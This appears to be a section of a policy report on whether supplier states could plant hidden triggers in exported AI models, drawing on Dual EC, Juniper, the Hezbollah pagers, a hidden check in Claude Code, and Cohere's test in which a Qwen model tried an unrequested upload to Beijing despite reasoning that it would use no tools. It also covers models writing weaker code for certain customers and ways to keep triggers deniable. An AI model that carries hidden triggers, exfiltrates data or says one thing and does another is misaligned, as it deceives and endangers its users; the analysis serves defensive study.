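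Estimates of the shutdown's cost differ about tenfold. Khaleej Times' *Iran official says businesses' internet access may be restored in coming days* (2026) reports that a deputy minister put it at $3 to $4 million a day, and the monitoring group NetBlocks at more than $37 million. Over the first 18 days, that would total $54 to $72 million by the official estimate, or about $670 million by NetBlocks's. The government had an obvious reason to give a low number. Another official warned that internet businesses could survive for about 20 days on average, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*.

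Despite the cost, Iran began a second shutdown on 28 February, as military strikes on the country escalated. It lasted 88 days, according to Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026). At NetBlocks's January rate, it would have cost about $3.3 billion. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) describes people with online careers who lost their incomes. In *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026), Prakash argues that the government now treats isolation as a long-term strategy.

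Iran may be prepared to go as far as cutting off electricity. In September 2026 a deputy communications minister said the state would have to do so in a crisis if Starlink, a satellite internet service, spread widely (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Failed filters would be a minor problem for a government willing to do that. China has a much larger online economy to protect, so it would have more reason to try keyword lists and extra reviewers before resorting to a shutdown.

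The January shutdown also coincided with mass killing. A US-based rights group had confirmed 5,848 deaths by late January, 209 of them members of the security forces, and was investigating about 17,000 more. The government counted 3,117. Rights groups say the blackout helped hide the crackdown and made the dead harder to count. The timing does not prove that fewer people would have died with the internet on. But if a supplier state disabled a filter to help protesters, the government might cut the network sooner, which would leave the protesters worse off than they were with a working filter.

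### When a few hours could matter

A gap is most useful when news is already spreading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the audience for a banned video doubles every 20 minutes while the filter is down, so that it grows 64-fold in two hours. A video that 100 people had seen when the gap opened would reach 6,400, which is very few in a large country, while one that 10,000 had seen would reach 640,000. Censors can delete the video afterwards, but viewers will still know what was in it, and some will have saved a copy. In an ordinary week there may be no such video, and the platform could remove most of what got through before many people saw it.

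Even a brief gap may well do more than the Beijing experiment suggests. Chen and Yang measured whether people changed their reading habits and beliefs over a year and a half. People who already want to protest may need only a time and a place, which can spread in minutes. Chinese censors appear to recognise the danger. Chen and Yang cite work by King and colleagues showing that the censors give priority to removing posts about collective action.

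A visible failure could also change what people believe about one another. Many people join a protest only if they expect others to come, and under censorship they cannot easily tell how many share their anger. If thousands of banned posts stayed up for an evening, readers would see that others were angry and know that other readers could see it too. The failure might also make the government look weak.

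This argument is convincing for a failed filter on a large domestic platform, where the potential protesters already are, but much weaker for a gap in the firewall, since few of them would be on the foreign sites it opened up. Even on a domestic platform, organisers can't prepare for the gap unless someone tells them when it will come, and each person who knows might leak the timing. The police can also read uncensored posts, so a public call to gather in a square tells them where to go.

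People already on the streets may not need a gap in censorship. In Iran, huge demonstrations continued for several days after the network shutdown began. Some scholars think shutdowns can encourage protest, because people who lose their usual media turn to talking face to face.

The best time for an open failure is therefore probably the early days of a protest, when people are sharing news but the government has not yet cut the network. That period lasted more than a week in Iran, but Uganda had none around its election because the government switched off the internet two days before voting.

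## Dual_EC_DRBG and the Hezbollah pagers: products sold with a hidden function

A supplier can time a trigger well only if the target already has the product that contains it. At least two governments seem to have achieved this with other technologies. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wrote a method for generating random numbers that appears to have had a secret master key, and steered it into American and international standards. Anyone could use the method, and American companies did. Israel, by contrast, made thousands of pagers with explosives inside for a single buyer, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party.

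### How a random-number generator can have a master key

Encryption software makes secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. Computers have little true randomness, so a program called a generator uses it to produce a long stream of numbers. The generator stores a secret number called its state. Whenever other software requests random numbers, the generator calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Some outputs are sent unencrypted over the network, which is harmless as long as nobody can use them to work out the state.

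Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, combines its state with a fixed value called Q to get the output, and with another called P to get the next state. The standard prints both values, which are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which much modern encryption relies. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC* that if P equals Q multiplied by some number d, anyone who knows d can multiply an output by d to get the next state, and then predict the outputs that follow.

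A small version with ordinary powers works the same way. After each calculation, divide by 23 and keep only the remainder. Let Q be 5 and d be 3, so that P is 5³, or 125, which leaves 10. If the secret state is 7:

1. The generator's output is 5⁷, or 78,125, which leaves 17.
2. Its next state is 10⁷, or 10,000,000, which leaves 14.
3. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows d calculates 17³, or 4,913, which also leaves 14.

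Anyone could find d by trial and error with numbers this small, but the real standard uses numbers so large that no publicly known method can find it in a reasonable time. The real outputs also omit a small part of each value, so an eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

Whoever chose P and Q could have picked d first and kept it. Nobody else can tell from the two values whether that happened.

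### A public warning that changed little

The NSA supplied the values. In October 2004 John Kelsey of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency preparing the standard, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer on the project, replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

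The International Organization for Standardization adopted Dual EC in 2005. Most voting countries had already approved a draft without it, but the United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement. NIST adopted Dual EC in June 2006. An appendix to its standard explained how users could generate their own P and Q, but a product could get federal certification only with the NSA's values.

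Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, publicly warned of the possible back door in August 2007 in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. That November, Schneier (2007) advised readers in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. The generator also puzzled him, because it was about a thousand times slower than the others in the standard and seemed too obvious to be a trapdoor. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and left Dual EC in the standard.

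Cryptographers thought nobody would choose such a generator, so they considered the matter closed. But the security company RSA made it the default in a widely used software package, and Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA said it would never knowingly have installed a back door. Dozens of other commercial packages offered Dual EC as an option. An expert warning about an AI model might have just as little effect on a police force that had already signed a contract, although a government has more reason to listen when the suspected supplier is foreign.

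Ordinary use could also disable the back door. The 2006 standard let users mix extra data, such as the time, into the state, and this often stopped an eavesdropper from working out the next state from an output. A March 2007 revision added a calculation that made the back door work again, provided the eavesdropper could guess the extra data. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this better. Retraining can likewise break a trigger in an AI model by accident, but the supplier could not repair a copy that the adopter had already downloaded.

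On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC, removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014, and later finalized the removal (NIST, 2014).

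Bernstein and colleagues also worked with others to test whether the back door was practical. They did not know the NSA's d, so they replaced P and Q with their own values in several real encryption packages. A small computing cluster then took under three seconds to break a connection that used one RSA package, about an hour for another RSA package, and up to three hours for Microsoft's.

There is still no public proof that the NSA kept d or used it. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt it because it was so slow. His account is hard to reconcile with the payment to RSA.

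### How intruders took over the back door at Juniper

Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypt traffic between a customer's offices, in 2008. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees, who said the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Juniper's engineers already knew about the suspected back door.

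Juniper took two precautions. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and it designed the software to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator before anyone could see it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) analyzed dozens of versions of the software and found that a programming error introduced in a 2008 release caused it to skip the second generator. That release also lengthened one of the random values that each device sends unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes to recover Dual EC's state, so 20 would have been too few. From then on, anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could have read some of its customers' traffic. Juniper has never explained how it chose that Q.

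In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's systems and replaced its Q with one for which they presumably knew d. The only other change they had to make was updating a self-test to match, because Juniper's engineers had already built everything else the attack required. Anyone who knew the old d lost access when Q changed.

Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015. Testing the output could not have revealed the change, because the numbers looked as random as before. After the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that its own Q and the second generator protected them, but the second generator had never run and the Q in the software was no longer Juniper's. Juniper first responded in 2015 by restoring its old Q. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the independent research.

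Checkoway and colleagues did not know who the intruders were. Bloomberg, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, identifies them as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China denies hacking of any kind. NetScreen's customers included US military agencies, major banks and most of the world's largest telecommunications companies, but nobody has publicly identified a customer whose traffic the intruders read. If the attribution is right, a back door that was probably designed for American spying may have let China read American traffic for about three years.

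The affair seems to have made the NSA more careful. Claims Journal, reprinting a 2020 Reuters article, quotes three former senior intelligence officials who said the agency must now weigh the possible fallout before it seeks a back door in a commercial product, and must arrange for some kind of warning in case an adversary finds and exploits it. Another former official said such efforts continue because the access is too valuable to give up. The NSA therefore weighs the harm from exposure against the benefits, much as the timing model does when it accounts for that harm, and apparently still finds some back doors worthwhile.

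### Every copy carries the trigger

Dual EC's master key was hard to steal. It was a long number that never had to leave its owner's computers, and nobody could learn it by watching the back door in use. The NSA calls this kind of access "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us".

A trigger in an AI model is usually much easier to copy, because its signal has to pass through the adopter's data. Once one of the adopter's analysts recognises the signal, the adopter can use it too. A supplier could in theory build a trigger that responds only to a signal with a valid digital signature, but the model would then need a mechanism for checking signatures, and inspectors might find that mechanism.

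Suppose the United States plants a secret phrase in an American open-weight model, so that any filter built on the model passes posts containing the phrase. A foreign censor installs the model. An American social network also installs it to remove terrorist recruitment videos, and an allied police force installs it to search for them. When the United States uses the phrase, the censor's engineers find it in their records. They could publish it to embarrass the supplier, or keep it secret and use it to get propaganda past the American network's filter.

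Retraining may have removed the trigger from the network by then, but its operators would not know to check. The supplier state could warn its companies and allies beforehand, but that would mean telling many more people the secret. It could also give them a clean version under the same name, but anyone who obtained both files could compare them and see that they differed. Or it could do nothing and hope. Juniper's customers were in roughly that position, since the Pentagon had insisted on an algorithm that another country could use against it.

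How much damage this does at home depends on the trigger. A trigger that makes cameras miss ten particular agents is of little use to anyone else, but one that hides anyone wearing a certain pattern would be useful to every spy who learned about it, including the adopter's own spies when they travelled to a country that used the same model.

The takeover at Juniper is a less important precedent for AI. The existing back door let the intruders change one constant instead of rewriting large parts of the software. But an intruder who can replace an AI developer's model file before release does not need an existing trigger. Every round of training changes huge numbers of weights, so one more alteration would not stand out as it would in ordinary code. With a planted trigger, a leak of its signal is a much greater danger than someone else rebuilding it.

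### What the Snowden disclosures cost American firms

Snowden's documents also revealed PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained users' data from American internet companies. Foreign customers might have stopped buying from American firms as a result, and several analysts tried to estimate the loss. The first was Castro (2013), who wrote *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. It covered companies that store customers' data and run customers' software on their own computers. The market research firm Forrester replied in *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* that Castro's estimate was too low. Forrester later lowered its own estimate in *PRISM's Business Impact*, while ITIF (2015) concluded that Castro's estimate had been too low.

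| Estimate | What it covers | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Castro, August 2013 | Cloud providers, 2014–2016 | $21.5–35 billion |
| Forrester, August 2013 | IT service providers, to 2016 | Up to $180 billion |
| Forrester, revised | Cloud and outsourcing, three years | $47 billion |
| ITIF, June 2015 | The whole technology industry | Probably far more than $35 billion |

None of these estimates simply counts lost sales. Castro expected American providers to hold 55 to 65 percent of the foreign cloud market in 2016, instead of the 75 percent forecast before the leaks. He based this partly on a survey of an industry group's members, in which 10 percent of those outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56 percent were less likely to use one. He admitted the data were thin. Forrester's $180 billion applied only if customers cared more about spying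 than about the benefits of the cloud, and most apparently did not. Forrester later found that fewer than a third of non-US companies had moved their data away from American partners. Its revised figure is still higher than Castro's, but it includes outsourcing as well as cloud services.

Later sales in Europe show no sign of a collapse. CIO reported in 2016, citing the research firm IDC, that American vendors' revenue from cloud infrastructure in Western Europe had grown two and a half times since the disclosures. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM together had 40 percent of that market in 2015, a third more than before. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have 70 percent.

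The forecasts were that customers would leave for European or Asian competitors, but in Europe the American firms gained market share. Synergy attributes this to scale, because no European company could match the American firms' spending. Customers who disliked American surveillance had few alternatives that were as good. The American firms might have grown even faster without the leaks, and sales figures can't rule that out.

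China was probably different. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* lists Cisco, Qualcomm, IBM, Microsoft and HP among the companies that reported lower sales there after the disclosures. China already had its own large equipment makers and a government that wanted to favour them, so the leaks may only have sped up a change that was already under way. Still, the contrast with Europe suggests that distrust reduces a supplier's sales most where customers have alternatives. Buyers of AI models often do, because they can download a competing open-weight model for free.

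Very little of the predicted loss can be attributed to back doors. Castro published his forecast in August 2013, a month before newspapers reported on the NSA's work on standards, so it was about PRISM and similar programs. The later estimates cover reactions to American surveillance in general, and none separates out Dual EC. ITIF's 2015 report criticizes US officials for promoting weak security, but doesn't estimate the resulting losses separately.

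RSA is the clearest example of a company hurt by a back door. According to Claims Journal, it lost credibility and customers after the reports of its $10 million contract. It was sold years later, but the sale may have had nothing to do with Dual EC. A supplier state estimating its own losses from exposure would learn more from RSA than from the industry-wide forecasts, because RSA itself distributed the suspect component. However, nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for RSA's losses.

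### The pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah members exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. The next day, some of the group's walkie-talkies exploded too. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track its members' mobile phones. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

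The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a small Taiwanese company. The company said it had not made them and had only licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a firm registered in Budapest. The Hungarian government described BAC as a trading intermediary with no factory in the country. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two more shell companies concealed who was behind it. BAC also sold ordinary pagers to other customers but produced Hezbollah's separately, with explosives in the batteries.

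Reuters reported that Hezbollah checked the pagers with airport security scanners, which raised no alarm, and that it noticed the batteries draining faster than expected but was not seriously worried. An adopter that scanned an AI model and found nothing might be reassured in the same way.

According to Axios, Israel had planned to save the pagers for the opening of an all-out war, but set them off early because it worried that Hezbollah was becoming suspicious. The timing model predicts such early use when a weapon suddenly becomes less likely to survive a further wait. Using the pagers early may not have wasted them, since Israel greatly expanded its bombing within days and killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, on 27 September.

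The walkie-talkies had lasted much longer. The Washington Post reported that they had been in Lebanon since 2015, and that Israel had used them for nine years to listen to Hezbollah while holding the explosives in reserve. A trigger in an AI model would be unlikely to last nearly as long, because models, unlike walkie-talkies, are retrained.

Lebanese authorities counted 12 dead from the pagers, two of them children, and more than 2,700 wounded. Over the two days the explosions killed at least 37 people and wounded about 3,000. Many lost eyes or fingers. A Hezbollah official told Reuters that injuries had put 1,500 fighters out of action, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many of the wounded were fighters, members with civilian jobs, or bystanders. Israel had chosen its buyer carefully, but it could not know who would be holding or standing near each pager when it exploded.

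Gold Apollo had to explain itself to the world's press. Taiwanese investigators searched its premises and questioned its founder, Hsu Ching-kuang, who called the affair very embarrassing. In November prosecutors closed the case after finding no evidence that any Taiwanese company or citizen had taken part. Israel did not have to pay for the orders Gold Apollo lost, and there do not appear to be public figures for how many there were.

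### One buyer or everyone

Selling to a single customer gave Israel several advantages that the publisher of an open-weight model lacks. Israel knew who had the rigged pagers and could reach them at any time, because pagers are built to receive messages. People in Israel and allied countries were unlikely to be carrying pagers from that batch. The seller, BAC, also did not need to protect future business, since it existed to make this sale and could disappear afterwards. The closest precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that American and West German intelligence secretly owned, which sold rigged cipher machines to foreign governments for decades.

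An AI company that publishes a model could lose much of its reputation and business in many countries if investigators found a trigger in it. A supplier state might therefore prefer to sell a customised surveillance system through an intermediary, with the trigger only in the adopter's copy. The state's allies would then not receive the trigger, and researchers who examine published models would not have access to it. The state would also know roughly what the adopter used the model for.

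A state could even use another country's brand. Many open-weight licences allow a company to modify a model and sell the result, so a front company could take a well-known foreign model, train a trigger into it and market it as a version for police work. The original developer would then face the first accusations, as Gold Apollo did. It could point to its published file, which would not contain the trigger, but that defence would take time, and some customers might leave anyway.

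The front company would have to win the contract. Hezbollah bought pagers through obscure middlemen partly because it had trouble buying openly. A government that wants a national camera network can usually buy from a large, established vendor, and it will expect years of support. A front company with no other police customers would look suspicious, but if it built up many of them, it would have a real business to lose. The method works best against a small or isolated government, which sanctions may already force to buy through intermediaries.

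## Claude Code, Nvidia's H20 and Qwen: what suspicion costs an exporter

An AI company that sells under its own name can't disappear after one sale the way BAC could. Before planting a trigger in the company's models, its government would want to know how many customers the company would lose if somebody found it. Nobody has publicly caught an AI supplier with a planted trigger, so there is no direct evidence. But in 2025 and 2026 three large suppliers came under suspicion of something similar: Nvidia over its H20 chips, Anthropic over its programming tool Claude Code, and Alibaba over one of its Qwen models. Their customers' reactions give a rough idea of how much business a supplier would lose from suspicion alone.

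### The hidden check in Claude Code

Claude Code writes and repairs software. It runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's Claude models, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic bars customers in China, but some gain access through VPNs or proxy services, according to AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026).

On 2 April 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code with an undisclosed check. Techzine's *A world turned upside down* reports that the program compared the user's time zone and proxy settings with two hidden lists. One reportedly contained the networks of Chinese companies and AI labs, including Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot AI. The program looked for the time zones of Shanghai and Urumqi, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. When it found a match, it changed the date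 format and one punctuation mark in the system prompt, the instructions sent with each request to the model. Anthropic could recognise these changes, but a user would hardly notice them.

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 reverse-engineered the program and described the check on 30 June. An Anthropic engineer then said it was an experiment to catch unauthorised resellers and people distilling Claude, and that the next release would remove it. Anthropic had a recent reason to worry about distillation. On 10 June it had told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 28.8 million messages with Anthropic's models in about six weeks.

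China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned on 8 July of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code and advised users to uninstall or update the affected versions. Alibaba reportedly banned its staff from using Anthropic's products from 10 July and moved them to its own programming tool, Qoder (eWeek, *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide*, 2026). The report of the ban came from a single Reuters source, and Alibaba did not confirm it.

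As of mid-July, no public independent audit had shown that the check let anyone control a user's computer or steal code. The Chinese security firm Antiy examined the program and preferred the term "backdoor risk" to "spyware". Antiy's *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026) rates the evidence that the check existed as moderate to high. Antiy could only infer whether Anthropic's servers used the marks to block people or to give them worse answers. Anthropic's explanation fits what the program looked for, since a reseller or distiller in China would have a reason to use a proxy. It doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't tell users that the check used their time zone, although disclosure would have made the check easier to evade.

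The check was in the program rather than the model's weights, so the case is limited evidence about planted triggers. Although a patient person can read a program's code, unlike a model's weights, nobody published a description of the check for 89 days.

The case does show how a signal could reach a trigger. The software around a model can write information into the prompt in a form that people overlook, so an adopter that imports a model with the supplier's software could import both the trigger and the means of setting it off. Antiy similarly compares the case to *Sleeper Agents*, in which the model wrote safe or unsafe code depending on the year in the prompt. Antiy accepts that the paper is not evidence of a trigger in Anthropic's products.

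Anthropic probably lost few sales in China from the exposure, since it did not allow customers there. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers it lost in other countries. The case is better evidence of how quickly a government and a company can react. The government warning came eight days after the Reddit post, and Alibaba's reported ban took effect two days later. Alibaba could act quickly because it had its own product to switch to.

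### Nvidia's H20 and the orders that never came

Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip to be weak enough to sell in China under US export rules. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking technology. In May Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where an exported chip is, mainly to stop smuggling. The regulator also said that American experts considered the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely to be mature. It published no technical evidence with the summons.

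Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches into chips, because hackers could use them too. Juniper's customers faced the same danger from Dual EC.

China had been a large market for Nvidia, with $17.1 billion of sales in the year to January 2025, or about 13 percent of the company's revenue. Its later results show what happened to the H20:

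| Quarter | Restrictions | H20 sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February–April 2025 | US licence requirement from 9 April | $4.6 billion |
| May–July 2025 | US licence requirement all quarter | None to customers in China |
| August–October 2025 | US licences for some customers, but Chinese official pressure not to buy | About $50 million |

American export controls had closed the market before the summons. Suspicion cannot explain the fall to zero, because the second quarter had ended four days earlier.

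The third quarter is a better test. Washington began to grant licences in August, and Nvidia told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if geopolitical problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth. Suspicion could therefore have cost it at most about $5 billion in those three months.

The true figure is probably much lower, because China had other reasons to refuse the chips. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The US government also wanted 15 percent of the revenue. In September the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying a different Nvidia chip, after concluding that Chinese chips were as good as the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. The regulators may have wanted those companies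 to buy Huawei's chips, whether or not they believed Nvidia's had a backdoor.

Later events also suggest that industrial policy mattered more. Washington approved the sale of a stronger chip, the H200, to China, but in February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had earned nothing from H200 sales there and did not know whether China would allow the chip to be imported. Other countries did not follow China's lead. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $57 billion, up 62 percent from a year earlier. If buyers elsewhere had believed the accusation, some of them should have hesitated.

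### The upload that Qwen attempted

The third case involves an open-weight model, so it is closest to the kind of export where a planted trigger would be most useful. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send data to a server in Beijing during a security test. People had downloaded the model more than three million times since August, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

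Cohere had asked the model to write a rule that would detect a malicious download. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the computer had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test text to a storage folder on Alibaba's cloud service, though it had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere had isolated the test computer from the internet.

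Cohere says the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). A service that handles ten million calls a week could still have up to 100 cases in that time. At one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An adopter that tested the model a few thousand times before installing it would almost certainly miss it.

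To find out what had caused the model's behavior, Cohere gave it the start of its own command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 percent of these runs, the model tried to contact the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an instruction to save a download to disk, the share of runs in which the model wrote a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share that included a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. These figures are less alarming than they look because Cohere had already started the network command for the model.

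Three days later the security firm Check Point published its own test in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It cut off the upload command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. No single destination can therefore have appeared more than 13 times. If Alibaba had trained the model to send data to one collection point, that address should have come up much more often.

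In a second experiment, Check Point swapped the order of two common download tools in the command, which changed how often the model went on to contact a network. This looks more like a model continuing a familiar pattern than one carrying out a hidden instruction.

There is more evidence for an accident in the details of the original attempt:

- The upload contained only a fixed test text. The model did not include the file list or network settings that it had just read.
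- The same prompt produced a correct detection rule when Cohere ran it again. The triggers that researchers plant in laboratories usually work most of the time before retraining.
- The storage folder did not exist when a journalist looked for it on the day of Cohere's announcement, according to Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*. It may have existed during the test.
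- Alibaba may well have trained the model on practice computers connected to its own cloud. A model that learned to store files there could occasionally repeat the habit elsewhere, and Cohere accepts this as a possible explanation.

Some security specialists thought the model was trying out the activity it had to detect. That is less convincing because the task was about downloading and running a file, but the model tried to upload one. Wes also points out that Check Point's replays start after the model has decided to use a tool, so they provide little evidence of how often it would make that decision by itself.

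Cohere has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells competing models to governments and wants them to set rules on where models come from. It published no equivalent tests of other companies' models or its own, so its report doesn't show whether Qwen is unusual. A training quirk is the most likely explanation, but an unplanned upload can still leak a customer's data.

### Models that write weaker code in some contexts

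Small but regular differences in a model's behaviour are a problem for investigators, as well as rare behaviour. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when its instructions said the customer was a US defence contractor than when they said it was a Chinese organisation.

The American security firm CrowdStrike published a similar finding about DeepSeek-R1 in November 2025. The model wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time when the request had no political content, and 27.2 percent of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. It refused 45 percent of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so the behaviour came from the model, not from a filter on DeepSeek's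 website.

These results resemble a planted trigger in one respect, because a few words in the input make the model perform worse for some people. But CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had caused this deliberately. Training a model to follow China's rules on political content may also worsen its work on banned subjects. A model could learn from its training material to associate American defence companies with hostility, without anyone deliberately training it to sabotage their code.

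The small effects are consistent with an accident, since mentioning Tibet added serious flaws to only about 8 programs in 100. But a careful saboteur might also choose a small effect because it is harder to notice. Suppose a model normally writes flawed code 20 percent of the time, and one customer's name raises this by 19 percent, to 23.8 percent. A tester would need about 1,850 programs for that customer and as many for another to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few customers would run such a test unless they already suspected something.

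A weak effect would not help much against a camera network, because a wanted person gains little if the cameras miss him slightly more often than they miss others. A weak effect could do more harm in software, where an attacker may need only one flaw. A supplier state might therefore gain more from a model that helps write a surveillance system's code than from one that matches faces, though it would still have to find the flaws and get into the system.

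### Why an accident and a trigger can look alike

Investigators can check whether the same signal produces the same behaviour every time, whether models from other countries respond the same way, and whether the behaviour would help the supplier state. The supplier's training records would be more useful than any of these checks, but a guilty supplier could alter them first, and even an innocent one might refuse to reveal its methods to a competitor's government.

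This uncertainty partly protects a guilty supplier. If a filter let through posts on one banned subject, the company could blame missing examples in its training data. Face-recognition systems are less accurate for some people than for others, so failing to recognize one dissident would prove little. Even a reliable trigger doesn't show who planted it, as the laboratory tests showed.

The more useful a trigger is, the harder it is to pass off as an accident. If a camera network never recognises ten people, it could be a coincidence, but that becomes hard to believe if all ten turn out to be agents of the same foreign service. A failure that happens only when someone posts a strange phrase, on the night of a protest, would be almost as hard to explain away. A supplier state can keep its deniability by planting a vague and unreliable trigger, but then it can't count on it in a crisis.

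The same uncertainty is dangerous for an innocent supplier, because how customers interpret odd behaviour depends on what they already believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of models with a planted trigger eventually do something that seems to favour their maker's country, and that 30 percent of innocent models do too. A company that had put the chance of a trigger at 1 percent should raise it to about 2.6 percent after seeing such behaviour. A rival government that had put it at 30 percent should raise it to about 53 percent. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but only the government is likely to stop using the model.

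Nvidia could deny that the H20 contained a backdoor, but it could not prove this to a Chinese government that had its own reasons to doubt American chips. Anthropic really had included a secret check, so its further denials were harder to believe. Antiy wrote that Anthropic's links with US intelligence would make users around the world more suspicious.

### Which customers would leave

Governments tend to react first. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from official devices within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, over data security rather than a planted trigger. According to a Taiwanese news report, *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* (林, 2026), the US Department of Homeland Security has since asked federal civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek's models from their purchases. A government loses little by banning a foreign model when it can buy another, and its officials would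 have to answer for any leak.

Private customers have been far less cautious. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in the year before March 2026. That period followed the early bans on DeepSeek and included CrowdStrike's study. Chinese models also handled more than 30 percent of requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

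On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees complained that American firms were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider the practice a security risk and want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

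So suspicion alone has not ruined Chinese AI exports. American cloud companies likewise gained market share in Europe after the Snowden disclosures. Downloads are an imperfect measure, though, because one company can download a model many times and the developer earns nothing directly from downloads. Losing paying cloud customers would hurt Alibaba more than losing downloads.

Banks, hospitals and telephone companies probably fall between governments and ordinary businesses, though there is little direct evidence about them. They have more to lose from a leak than a food delivery company does, and many would have to stop using a model if a regulator told them to. The House chairs warned that removing Chinese models later would take years, which suggests that some customers would keep using them long after deciding to stop.

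None of these cases shows what customers would do if investigators proved that a supplier had deliberately sabotaged a government's system. The losses would surely be larger. The table gives an example with invented numbers for a company that sells to all three groups.

| Customers | Share of sales | Leave after suspicion | Leave after proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | 10% | 50% | 90% |
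| Regulated industries | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 65% | 3% | 20% |
| **Total sales lost** | | **About 11%** | **37%** |

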